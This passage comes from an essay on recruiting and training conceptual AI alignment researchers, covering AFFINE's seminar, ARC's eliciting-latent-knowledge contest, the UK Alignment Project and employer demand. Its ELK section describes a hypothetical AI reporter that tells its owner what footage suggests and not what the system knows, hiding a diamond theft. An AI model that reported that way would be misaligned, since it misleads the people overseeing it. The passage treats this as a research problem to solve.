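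Some of them did better that way. The fund recommended $593,000 in 2025 and $500,000 in 2026 for the research programme of Sam Eisenstat, one of MIRI's workshop recruits. Donors were apparently more willing to fund one researcher's programme than an institution for people with different programmes.

AFFINE turned to teaching in 2026. Bagiński, the former PIBBSS fellow, led a plan for a month-long seminar at a country house in the Czech Republic, followed by an 11-month fellowship for about ten of the participants. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) budgeted $179,520 for the seminar, which a private donor covered, and up to $1.6 million for the whole scheme. The organisers thought it very likely that no fellow would produce clearly promising research, but they hoped to end up with people who understood the problem deeply and could explain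 it to governments or start organisations.

Several theorists commented on the plan before it went ahead. Johannes C. Mayer objected that AFFINE had no account of what makes someone good at alignment research, and so could not teach it. In his own teaching, he had struggled to get people to attempt the hard problems. They avoided them by turning to easier questions or studying more mathematics, which may be difficult but has a clear path. Bagiński replied that people first need to know which lines of thought fail and why. He planned to put a lot of effort into teaching research skills, but did not expect most participants to acquire them.

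Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, supported the plan but thought learning to do this research probably takes several years. He warned that participants might lose much of the benefit of one month without something longer to follow it. Richard Ngo, another supporter, questioned the selection criteria. AFFINE wanted decent team players who would care about saving the world, and Ngo thought this might exclude some of the most interesting scientists and favour people whose motives make them worse at open-ended theory.

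The seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May with 30 participants, and AFFINE added an online version because so many people had applied. Good mentors were scarce, so participants did much of the teaching. They used an app to list topics they could explain and to book sessions with each other. *AFFINE a retrospective* names 19 mentors, including Demski, Kosoy, Linsefors and Mayer himself. Some of the 19 came only briefly.

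Much as Mayer had predicted, the organisers struggled to keep participants on the hard questions. They had told people that nobody would judge them on output, but participants didn't believe it and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant recalled a compulsory midway session where the organisers told everyone to stop concentrating on presentable results. The organisers said they finally succeeded by telling participants plainly that they wanted ambitious theory and expected no real headway within the month.

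Participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of ten when asked how strongly they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the problem. All five people at Refine also highly recommended that programme, although none of them met its target. Peer teaching has a further weakness in a subject without agreed standards, because participants can pass on a misunderstanding that nobody present can correct. This may not have mattered much with 19 mentors around for at least part of the month, but it would matter in a larger or cheaper version.

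The 11-month fellowship was still a plan a month after the seminar ended, so Benson-Tilsen's warning applies to the first group. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and asked donors to pay its three core organisers the minimum wage for two months while they prepare. It has also been discussing a collaboration with the organisers of PIBBSS.

### Iliad

Iliad (2026) selects people for its programmes on their estimated mathematical strength, whether or not they have a doctorate or a previous commitment to agent foundations. Its four-week introductory course has 20 modules, one for each working day. Iliad estimates about 6.5 hours of teaching a day, or around 130 hours in total. A MATS fellow may get only ten hours alone with a mentor, but can spend them discussing their own research.

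A course takes much less specialist time per student than mentoring, because one specialist can teach the field's existing knowledge to a whole room. But it can't replace someone reading a beginner's own attempt and explaining why it fails. Iliad therefore treats the course partly as a trial, and says that people who do very well may go on to its mentored fellowship. Later in 2026 it added three more fellowship groups, and Gietelink Oldenziel cited the number and quality of applicants as the reason.

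### Trained scientists or committed beginners

| Programme | Participants | Mentors or leaders | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS 2022 | 20 | 14 | 12 weeks |
| PIBBSS 2023 | 18 | 11 | 3 months |
| Dovetail 2024–25 | 4 | 1 | 3 months, then 4 more |
| Dovetail 2025–26 | at least 6 | 2 | 10 weeks, up to a year for some |
| AFFINE 2026 | 30 | 19, some only briefly | 1 month |

PIBBSS uses many mentors, with fewer than two fellows for each, but an experienced scientist may need very little of a mentor's time. One mentor in 2023 said that meetings were mostly spent hearing what the fellow had found that week and encouraging him to continue. Another gave very little guidance and received pages of useful mathematics and philosophy every week. PIBBSS chose which comments to publish, so these are probably its best cases. Even so, they differ sharply from Dovetail, where one leader could not keep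 up with four fellows.

Scientists recruited from other fields may drift into other work. Their universities reward papers in their own disciplines, and their skills are often just as useful in interpretability, where results come faster and there are more jobs. Muehlhauser had worried about the same kind of drift after MIRI's workshops. Someone already committed to agent foundations is less likely to leave, but may take years to acquire the research skills that a PIBBSS fellow already has.

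No programme has published the figures needed to decide between the two. PIBBSS doesn't report how many of its former fellows do conceptual research, and Dovetail's first four fellows are too few to give a useful rate. The programmes have also begun to recruit each other's usual kinds of candidates. Dovetail now takes physicists who are new to alignment, and a PIBBSS fellow with a background in cognitive science later founded AFFINE's seminar.

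The best candidates for conceptual work are probably scientists and philosophers who already work on similar questions, such as decision theorists and people who study complex systems. They had the fewest translation problems at PIBBSS in 2022, though that finding is based on nine projects. Three months seems long enough to find out whether such a person can contribute, but keeping them in conceptual research takes a longer post, which these programmes could rarely offer until recently.

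## ARC and the UK Alignment Project: recruiting specialists with stated problems

At PIBBSS, scientists struggled most when they had to translate their own subject into machine learning terms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tried to do part of that translation in advance by stating problems that a mathematician or computer scientist can work on without first forming a view of alignment as a whole.

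Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. It soon had a reputation for being unusually abstract, according to a visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). At the start of 2022 Christiano and Mark Xu were its only researchers. They had just released a report on a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and were offering prizes for improvements on their attempts to solve it.

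### The diamond and the camera

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. A good predictor may know that one series of actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, so that the diamond would still appear to be there. To find out what the predictor knows, the owner trains a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

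The owner can supply correct answers only for cases that people understand, and two kinds of reporter would get all of those right. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal representation of events into words. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The two give different answers only when the footage is misleading, and the owner has no correct answers to train on in those cases. If simulating a person takes less computation than translating, training may well produce the simulator.

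The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a training method that would work even in the worst imaginable case. Its research resembled a game in which one person proposes a method and another describes a counterexample, a possible world where the method fails. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered at least $5,000 for a method that survived every counterexample it had already described.

One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator always gives the same answer for the same footage, while the translator's answer depends on whether the diamond is really there. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick among stories that fit the footage, so its answers would vary without being true.

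A subtler proposal was to penalise answers that change suddenly across a series of similar thefts. In the example, each thief is quicker than the last at putting a screen in front of the camera, and the tenth is so quick that the screen goes up between two frames. The translator's answers hardly change between the ninth theft and the tenth, but the simulator's switch from "gone" to "safe". The penalty fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the record but greatly changes what it describes. In that case, the translator's answers are the ones that change suddenly.

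Other entrants tried to recognise a simulator by looking inside it for a model of human behaviour. ARC answered that a simulator could go undetected if it were scrambled. Cryptographers study ways of scrambling a program so that it still runs but reveals almost nothing about how it works.

The game gives beginners a quick way to learn that an idea has failed, which Shimi found newcomers lacked. It involves no experiments, but a specific counterexample is much easier to check than a senior researcher's opinion that an approach looks unpromising. The game also shows why a cryptographer might be able to contribute on the first day.

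### 197 proposals

The Alignment Research Center had received 197 proposals by the time the contest closed in February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. Some contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen, but most followed approaches it had already considered. Nobody won the $50,000 ARC had offered for a promising new idea.

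That result is better for recruitment than it sounds. ARC had said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Xu wrote afterwards that ARC had spent about nine months on the problem, so a newcomer who rediscovers some of ARC's findings in six weeks has given good evidence of ability.

If reading and discussing each proposal took two hours, judging them all would have occupied one of ARC's two researchers for ten weeks. ARC admitted that its standards had shifted slightly halfway through and that it had no time to correct its mistakes. One entrant protested that ARC's counterexample did not apply to the proposal, and ARC replied that it might have misunderstood the idea. Unlike stating a problem, judging the answers takes more effort with every entrant.

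Another reader objected to the problem itself, arguing that data alone can never single out one reporter, so any solution must assume something about how the predictor works. The reader also argued that ARC's demand for a method that works in every case rules out the most promising approaches. Xu still put the chance of a complete solution at about one in three. Contestants had to accept ARC's framing to compete for the money.

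### Comparison with an open prize

An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, invited work on any part of alignment. Its four rounds between 2017 and 2019 drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to a history of the prize on the forum LessWrong. ARC's single problem drew about twice as many entries in a few weeks as the prize did in all four rounds.

ARC compares less favourably on prize money per entry. The four rounds paid out about $60,000, or about $600 per entry, while ARC paid about $1,400. The entries also differed, since an ELK proposal could be a short document and a contestant could submit several. In the first batch that ARC judged, 25 people sent 30 proposals. At that rate, 197 proposals would have come from about 160 people. A call for theorists does not necessarily attract fewer people, since hundreds ticked MATS's theory track, but ticking a box takes much less effort than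 the research that all of ARC's entrants had attempted.

The winners of the open prize are a better argument for stated problems. In the last round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* gave one of the two first prizes to Demski and Garrabrant for "Embedded Agency", which they had written as MIRI researchers. Several readers said they had not entered, or had lost interest, because the winners seemed to be people who would have done the work anyway. But a commenter who was evidently Kosoy said that, without the prize, a well-known essay setting out the learning-theoretic agenda would probably have appeared much later, or not at all. After this discussion, one of the organisers decided that beginners need gradual rewards, and that subsidies for studying and mentoring might work better than a competition for the best work.

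ARC's contest went some way towards that, with a known standard for winning and feedback on rough outlines. It still attracted people who were already close to the field. Ramana Kumar, who later agreed to help assess Refine's participants, received $3,000 for an existing proposal. ARC would also have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 if he had not been on its board.

### ARC's staff since the contest

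At least one winner joined ARC. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Jacob Hilton as winning $10,000 for his own proposal and sharing $5,000 with Holly Mandel for a joint one. By the summer of 2023 he was one of ARC's three permanent theorists, and he is now its vice-president for research. It is unclear whether the prize led to the job. Hilton was already an experienced researcher, with a PhD in set theory and work at OpenAI on training models from human feedback. He is an example of an empirical researcher who moved to theory, possibly by way of a stated problem.

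The Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its hiring requirements as its research problems became more definite. In early 2022, *ARC is hiring!* sought one or two researchers who were excited by the kind of game played in the ELK report. It welcomed people with no research background, though having thought a lot about alignment was a plus. By 2023, ARC wanted more people with strong training in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* explained that ARC's work had run into concrete problems in those subjects.

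The new problems came from a different approach to ELK. Fully proving how a large neural network behaves is usually infeasible, so ARC wanted rules for making careful estimates that later evidence can overturn. For example, if each of two units in a network is active 10% of the time, a first estimate is that both are active 1% of the time, which someone would revise after finding a common cause. A good enough argument of this kind would explain why a model does well in training. Researchers could then use it to detect when the model produced a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason, as with the picture in front of the lens.

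ARC published a few purely mathematical questions from this work, about filling in the missing entries of a matrix, but warned that they were "unusually difficult, self-contained and well-posed". Much of its research fell between formal problems and vague questions. Researchers broke it into smaller pieces, typically met with an adviser twice a week, and spent a significant part of their time discussing which questions to pursue.

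ARC grew slowly. In 2022 it hoped to expand significantly within a few years, and in 2023 it expected to offer permanent jobs to about half of its visiting researchers. It paused hiring in January 2024. ARC now lists five full-time researchers, three more than before the contest: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Xu is no longer on the list, and Christiano spent part of the period in government.

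ARC's recruits fit the strategy. Lecomte worked on computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires, before he turned to AI safety, and Winer's background is in statistical physics. Another recruit, George Robinson, had been a doctoral student in number theory. He has left ARC but hopes to lead a group in London working on the same agenda, so the field has not lost him so far.

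### The fellowship

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still tries people out before hiring them. It takes visiting researchers all year, typically for ten weeks, and most of its team began that way. ARC also has a stream at MATS. MATS says its autumn 2026 fellows received $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and money for computing. ARC's fellows work in its Berkeley office, usually on several projects, and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research.

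Applicants need the mathematics of a strong undergraduate at a leading university and some interest in joining ARC full-time by September 2027. Most projects are theoretical, such as finding a quick way to estimate a network's average output or finding a case where someone else's method fails. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* also requires applicants to be able to do productive research without a formal problem statement, because ARC's researchers spend a lot of time looking for the right one. Another MATS page about the stream lists this ability as only preferred. So even ARC, which is known for stating problems well, has trouble giving every newcomer a finished problem, and its best recruits are people who can help formulate one.

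### A contest with a score

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) stated a problem much more precisely. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited contestants to estimate the average outputs of a neural network with random weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and take the average, but halving the error that way takes four times as many runs. ARC wanted methods that estimate the averages from the weights, using the same amount of computing.

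A single artificial neuron shows how this can work. Suppose it adds three times one input to four times another, and outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is then 5/√(2π), or about 2.0, which can be calculated without running the neuron on any inputs. The calculation is hard in a deep network because neurons in later layers receive inputs that depend on one another in complicated ways. In the phase that opened on 18 June, the network grew from eight layers to 32 and the prizes rose to more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

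A computer can score these entries, which spares ARC the work of judging them by hand, as it did with 197 written proposals. Far more people can take part, including those who know nothing about alignment. But a random network has learned nothing, so it contains no hidden knowledge to find. ARC and AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest, describe random networks as a manageable first case before trained networks, which are much harder. A contestant can win without considering whether their methods would work on trained networks or expose a reporter that misleads its owner.

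ARC did not rely on the score alone. It set aside $30,000 across two phases for the methods it thinks most improve understanding. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC said it was less interested in finely tuned constants or opaque code optimised by a language model, although either might score well. Awarding this money requires some expert judgement, which the contest could otherwise largely have done without.

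### The Alignment Project

AISI has applied the same idea on a larger scale by paying specialists to work on alignment where they already are. It launched the Alignment Project in summer 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists complexity theory, information theory, cryptography, cognitive science and benchmark design among the research priorities. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a forum post from the time of the launch, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical".

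Some of these subjects have obvious links to alignment. Complexity theorists have long studied how a checker with little computing power can verify the claims of someone with far more. A person checking the work of a superhuman AI is in a similar position. A specialist can start with known theorems and ask which of their assumptions fail when the stronger party is a neural network.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that in February 2026 the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries and the fund grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Individual grants in the 2025 round ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average would have been £450,000 if the first round had used the whole fund, but it was probably lower because the government was already planning a second round.

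The Alignment Project can support 60 projects at once, far more than ARC or Dovetail could supervise, because most grantees can run their own research and many have universities or companies behind them. They still need some help with the part that is unfamiliar to them. The UK AI Security Institute offers them its alignment team's help in shaping projects and a researcher who knows the field to discuss ideas with. An hour a week for each project would add up to about one and a half full-time jobs, which is little staff time for 60 projects if an hour is enough.

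It is harder to establish how much of this research is conceptual, because no official figure shows what share of the 60 projects is theoretical. The share can't be inferred from the project's priorities, since cognitive science and benchmark design involve a good deal of experiment. There is also no official count of grantees who were new to alignment, and such a count could mislead, because some researchers may describe work they had already planned in terms that suit the funder.

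The grants also don't show that anyone will stay. A complexity theorist whose grant runs out has colleagues, students and a career in complexity theory to return to. This may not matter much if the problem was well chosen, since a theorem remains useful after its author has moved on. Such a person would count as a failure when measured by yield, even though the field got the result it paid for.

Departures matter more if specialists are expected to take over choosing problems. Christiano and Xu had to decide that honest reporting was a central difficulty before anyone could enter their contest, and ARC later had to decide that estimating a network's average output was a sensible step towards it. A mistake in either decision would misdirect everyone who worked on the problem afterwards, however good their mathematics. More grants will produce more people who can make such decisions only if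 some grantees stay long enough to learn how. AISI could use the second round to find out whether this is happening by recording how many of the first grantees return with alignment problems of their own.

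## What employers and senior researchers say is scarce

People in the field often say that it is short of researchers who can choose good problems. They may mean that few people can do this work, that organisations want to hire more of them, or that organisations have open posts for them. Any of these can be true without the others. In 2016, MIRI had money for a postdoctoral position but no suitable candidate. In the summer of 2024, Demski was an established conceptual researcher without a paid post. A research leader can also admire conceptual work but use the next salary to hire an engineer.

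### What technical teams wanted in 2024

MATS has interviewed employers twice. The first study, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), draws on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. It sorts people into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who work quickly through the questions on a research agenda. Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and develop new agendas. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

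Connectors are not quite the same as conceptual researchers. The study includes Christiano, Hubinger and Shlegeris among its examples and describes most connectors as able to design and run experiments. Its contributors favoured theory strongly grounded in experiments and believed there were few opportunities for any other kind. So even strong demand for connectors would not have meant jobs in agent foundations.

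Few organisations showed much interest in connectors, although most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted experienced iterators to clear a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators, while those with ten to 30 mainly needed amplifiers. A contributor to the study recalled many requests for something like 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. At that ratio, connectors would fill about 2–3% of new posts.

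Many aspiring connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes, and Yams and colleagues concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced connectors. Good conceptual researchers could therefore be rare even though many people applied for conceptual work. With jobs scarce, independent work was not an easy alternative, because the funders MATS interviewed already had many talented applicants and wanted more proposals in a few established directions.

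One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A small research organisation usually forms around one founder's agenda and has little use for a second. No organisation plans to hire a connector who might start a different one, however much good the new organisation would do. This is a serious objection to using the interviews to measure what the field needs, but they are still reasonable evidence about who could get a job in 2024.

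The study also affected the supply of researchers, because MATS decided to favour iterators when choosing trainees. It planned to treat its connectors more like residents, who need long contact with experienced people, and to put less weight on their short-term output.

### What had changed by late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Technical teams still strongly preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems do more of the daily work of running experiments. Interviewees in 2024 had not consistently agreed on how needs would change.

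A different definition may explain part of the change. Teichman describes connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is a higher standard than linking theory to experiments. MATS later said that AI companies wanted a mixture of connector and iterator, or at least iterators with exceptional research taste. If so, growing demand for conceptual ability could mostly raise the requirements for experimental jobs and create few new jobs for theorists.

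The main constraint on technical organisations was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. Even organisations with money could take on few beginners, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many before the quality of supervision falls. They therefore looked for people who could work almost unaided from the start, and they trusted direct experience of working with a candidate far more than credentials or interviews. A few large organisations had people who could supervise more staff, but internal limits on staff numbers prevented them from hiring.

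Employers also told Teichman that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. That casts doubt on any count of independent researchers that a programme makes on its last day.

More supervisors would not necessarily mean more agendas. A contributor to the 2024 study estimated that a good manager might make room for five to ten iterators without ever having an original idea about alignment. About 18 months after that study, Kidd told Into AI Safety that amplifiers were the easiest gain available to people building the field. Teichman's report suggests that training people to set agendas may be worth more than training people to work on existing ones. Both could be right, because connectors may be more valuable than amplifiers but much harder to find.

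All this evidence is soft. MATS describes the second study as a synthesis of impressions from interviews. It chose the organisations based on its own view of the field and did not report how many were technical, so "a majority" could mean seven out of twelve or fifteen out of sixteen. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not specifically checked, but its impression was that the three types were still sound and that the emphasis was shifting.

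The reader was worried about people preparing for connector jobs that might never appear. The worry is fair because, while a manager loses nothing by wrongly predicting what will be valuable in two years, a trainee who believes the prediction may lose those two years.

### What senior theorists mean by a shortage

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky complained of a shortage of ability. He wrote that after he had worked on the problem for 21 years, nobody else had produced such a list. He had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse. He was looking for people who could notice fatal difficulties without someone else pointing them out first, and he did not know how to train that ability. Because the field could not recognise real progress, he did not think more hiring would help much, and he thought a billion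 dollars would produce mostly noise.

The fact that nobody else had written such a list is weak evidence that nobody else could have. Other researchers may have disagreed with much of it or thought their time was better spent on something else. Yudkowsky wanted people who could have written the document from scratch, which is almost impossible for a newcomer because by 2022 few people could enter alignment research without having encountered his arguments. His failure to find a successor is stronger evidence of a shortage, since he had tried for years at an organisation with money and many applicants. But he judged whether anyone had succeeded, and someone who rated MIRI's other researchers more highly would see a less severe shortage.

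Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, is more hopeful about finding such people in other fields. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that one mark of a world-class theorist is creativity in finding definitions, and that this skill had enough chance of carrying over to alignment that quick progress was possible. He thought some of the right definitions might be fairly simple, because so few people had tried to find them. He is now recruiting mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists for Resolution, a new alignment organisation he co-founded.

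Yudkowsky had rejected almost exactly this plan. He argued that paying $5 million each to proven geniuses would not produce great alignment work. Most of them had made their names in fields where people can quickly tell good results from bad, and they might do much worse without that feedback. He conceded that very able people who were interested and had done the reading were a better bet than random strangers. Neither man based his view on a fair trial of such recruits. Resolution may provide one, though the two men might disagree about whether it had worked.

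Irving's experience in government supports what employers told MATS about senior staff. He said the institute found it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior researchers. Pay may explain some of this, because a government will struggle to match what AI companies offer.

Irving also told 80,000 Hours that AI companies used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but are "still not doing it". He blamed culture and history, especially the companies' long experience of experiments working well. Irving competes with these companies for staff, so he has reason to stress what they neglect. If he is right, they want theory but have not created jobs for it, and their stated interest is a poor guide to a theorist's chances of being hired.

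### A large funder and a shortage of founders

Resolution, first called Sequent, is by far the largest new source of jobs for theorists. Its founders came from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. In 2026, Resolution announced that it wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Many of them will not be conceptual researchers, because it planned to run experiments as well as work on theory, and to automate as much of the research as possible. At the time, it knew of no large alignment organisation focused on theory.

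Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has promised $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on a combination of successful hiring and the need for computing power. Almost a third of the grant is therefore uncertain, partly because nobody yet knows whether Resolution can find enough good people.

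Resolution had already described the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams as one of the obstacles to spending the money available for alignment. It admitted it might make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people as everyone else. Its founding, for example, took senior staff from the government team that ran the Alignment Project. When a theorist moves from one alignment organisation to another, the total number of vacancies stays the same.

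Theorists are scarce and funders will pay for them, but beginners gain little directly and may still have nowhere to apply. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledged that this could reduce their opportunities. It called that effect unwelcome because it expects new ideas to be especially valuable once AI systems can do more of the research, and it asked for suggestions about positions for younger researchers with their own agendas.

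### The job advertisements of 2026

The employers' forecast in MATS's second study runs until late 2027. If it is right, some vacancies for people who set agendas should already have appeared.

There is little sign of them at the large AI companies. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), posted on 30 June, is for someone who wants to "build and run elegant and thorough machine learning experiments". Anthropic asks for significant engineering or machine learning experience and prefers people who favor fast collaborative projects over long solo efforts. Most of MIRI's theorists would have been poor candidates. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* requires hands-on experience with large models. It also asks for "comfort turning ambiguous research questions into measurable experiments", which is close to the skill that Africa advised funders to look for, but OpenAI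 lists it as one requirement of an engineering job.

The need for both conceptual and engineering skill is even clearer at Google DeepMind. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say that conceptual arguments about future AI systems drive much of their safety team's work, which they believe sets it apart from the teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. But their researchers must also be fairly skilled engineers. They care most about how productive a candidate will be with AI coding agents, and they expect most people who decline to use these in the engineering interviews to fail. They also say the team will spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice. An engineer with good conceptual judgement could therefore do well there, but the team is unlikely to hire a theorist who can't program.

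Some nonprofits do want people to lead new work. In *Research Lead* (2026), advertised in April, FAR.AI seeks someone to develop an agenda, build a team around it and direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers. The role closely matches MATS's description of a connector, including the requirement to write code and run experiments. In *Research Scientist*, FAR.AI also invites senior researchers with a strong vision to propose new directions. Before some of its leaders helped found Resolution, Timaeus was hiring three research scientists and an engineer to apply its existing theory, and "potentially" a research lead.

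80,000 Hours listed a vacancy in late 2026 for a "Researcher, Conceptual Reasoning Capabilities" at Redwood Research, a small safety nonprofit. The pay was $350,000 to $850,000, the same as in the listing for an empirical researcher, and applicants needed at least five years' experience. Despite the title, the research is about how AI models reason. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld* describes Oesterheld's work at Redwood as improving how models reason about questions where nobody can verify the answer and argument is the best way forward. Whoever gets the job may do more to automate conceptual research than to carry it out.

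Such work still needs people with good conceptual judgement. Anthropic has built a test of conceptual reasoning from 1,461 arguments on subjects such as decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. Emery Cooper, a conceptual researcher who co-wrote the paper on scoring rules with Oesterheld and two MATS trainees, rated nearly all of them. Anthropic is therefore relying on a theorist's judgement to measure its models. This doesn't prove that other qualified judges were hard to find, since using one rater also keeps the standard consistent.

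The clearest new demand for conceptual researchers is again at Resolution, which advertised for a *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* in September 2026. The role covers questions such as what it means for a model to be honest and which conceptual work people should delegate to AI. Some projects will be mainly conceptual, and the ability to run experiments is helpful but not required. Applicants should be able to identify important questions where the concepts or the standards of success are still unclear. Early recruits will help set the team's unfinished agenda.

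Resolution's salaries suggest that it most values the judgement needed to lead large, ambiguous areas of work. Someone who can do this would start at about $451,000, while someone who can reliably complete a well-defined project would typically start at $236,000 or $346,000. The highest level pays $930,000. In 2024, employers showed little interest in paying for this kind of judgement.

The demand that employers predicted has begun to appear, but unevenly and mainly for experienced people. Advertisements don't record whether employers filled the posts or whom they hired. Much of the new hiring depends on Resolution, whose only funder for now is Coefficient Giving. Until Resolution finds other donors, if Coefficient Giving loses faith in the work, its theorists could lose their posts, as MIRI's did.

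## Explanations for the low yields, tested against the cases

By 2026 employers were advertising for people who could choose and lead conceptual work, but no programme had shown that it could reliably produce them. People in the field have offered six main explanations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The ability is rare | A few people do most of the good work, and they need little teaching |
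| The field is preparadigmatic, so nobody knows what to teach | Courses add little, and judges disagree about who has succeeded |
| Mentors are few | Trainees do better with more of a mentor's time |
| Money and posts are few | Trained people leave when their pay stops, and rich organisations can hire |
| Incentives draw people to easier problems | People and programmes begin with hard questions and drift towards checkable ones |
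| The research programme is unpromising | Able people leave even while someone is paying them |

Some of the disappointment can be explained without any of these. About one in nine newcomers to MIRI's workshops became a colleague, which is respectable for events lasting three days to three weeks. Few other programmes aimed to produce independent researchers. Shimi complained in the 2022 announcement of Refine that no existing programme was dedicated to creating independent conceptual researchers. It is harder to explain why longer contact, stipends and better teaching have produced so few more such researchers since then.

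### The exchange of January 2022

Two of the explanations conflict directly in the discussion of *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*. Chris Leong almost certainly wrote the post, and John Wentworth the main reply. Leong was trying to enter agent foundations himself, although he had not decided whether the research was important.

He compared his position with that of someone who wants to run safety experiments. That person can use good study materials, take a master's degree and a doctorate on a scholarship, or spend a few years in an ordinary machine learning job that builds the same skills. Each step also helps them find out whether the work suits them. A would-be theorist had none of this, and would learn little that other employers wanted.

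Theorists also had no equivalent of a published paper. A paper that passes review brings its author comments from experts and some credit even with people who can't judge the work. A forum post gets upvotes, which depend partly on how popular or accessible the post is and earn the author no credit outside the field. MIRI had so much money at the time that it had skipped its annual fundraiser, but Leong thought the most likely way into the field was to save enough to live on for three to 12 months, produce something impressive and then look for a grant. He suspected that many people never tried and that others started late.

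Wentworth accepted the facts but thought Leong had mistaken the cause. He wrote that in a preparadigmatic field, nobody knows which concepts to use, which skills to teach or how to judge the results, and anything people picked now would probably be wrong. In his view, study materials don't exist because nobody knows what to put in them, and a journal would confer false credibility because most people doing this research think most of the others are taking the wrong approach. He added that MIRI had tried internships and workshops, and "the yields just weren't that great", at least for new theorists.

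He also thought the obstacles did some good, because researchers in such a field have to find their own methods and explain their own standards, and training that spared them this would select the wrong people.

Leong replied that some of the obstacles mainly select people who have savings or live near San Francisco. If 20 of 100 newcomers would be good at the work, and a quarter of newcomers can afford six months without pay regardless of ability, then 5 good candidates and 20 others remain. The share of good candidates is still one in five, but the field has lost 15 of them. Wentworth's argument works only for obstacles that able people overcome more often than others do, such as having to find one's own question.

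Not every obstacle came from the kind of research. MIRI published less because it had chosen secrecy. Leong thought the lack of papers kept MIRI's work out of a widely read alignment newsletter, but the newsletter's writer answered that he had summarised almost everything substantial MIRI had made public in recent years. There was more public work on machine learning.

Leong's best counterexample was philosophy, which also lacks agreed answers and methods. Its teachers deal with this by teaching students a wide range of views. Philosophy has degrees, journals and salaried posts, so a field can have all of these without a paradigm. Wentworth answered that a solution would have to teach people to create paradigms, which he had never seen anyone do at scale, and that copying the career path of a settled science would not achieve this. He said he wasn't calling the problem hopeless.

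Another participant in the same discussion had urged people at MIRI to set up an apprenticeship modeled on a doctorate, but had met little interest. The disappointing yields that Wentworth cited therefore came from internships and from events lasting days or weeks, so they are poor evidence about what several years of teaching would do.

### What anyone can teach

The later record supports part of Wentworth's diagnosis. Judges disagree about success, as when MIRI and Open Philanthropy's reviewers reached very different verdicts on the same papers. Similarly, one researcher thought Refine had gone better than Shimi thought. Once ARC had stated a problem and a clear way for a proposal to fail, some entrants in its contest took only weeks to rediscover ideas from about nine months of ARC's work. This is what one would expect if a lack of standards had been holding beginners back.

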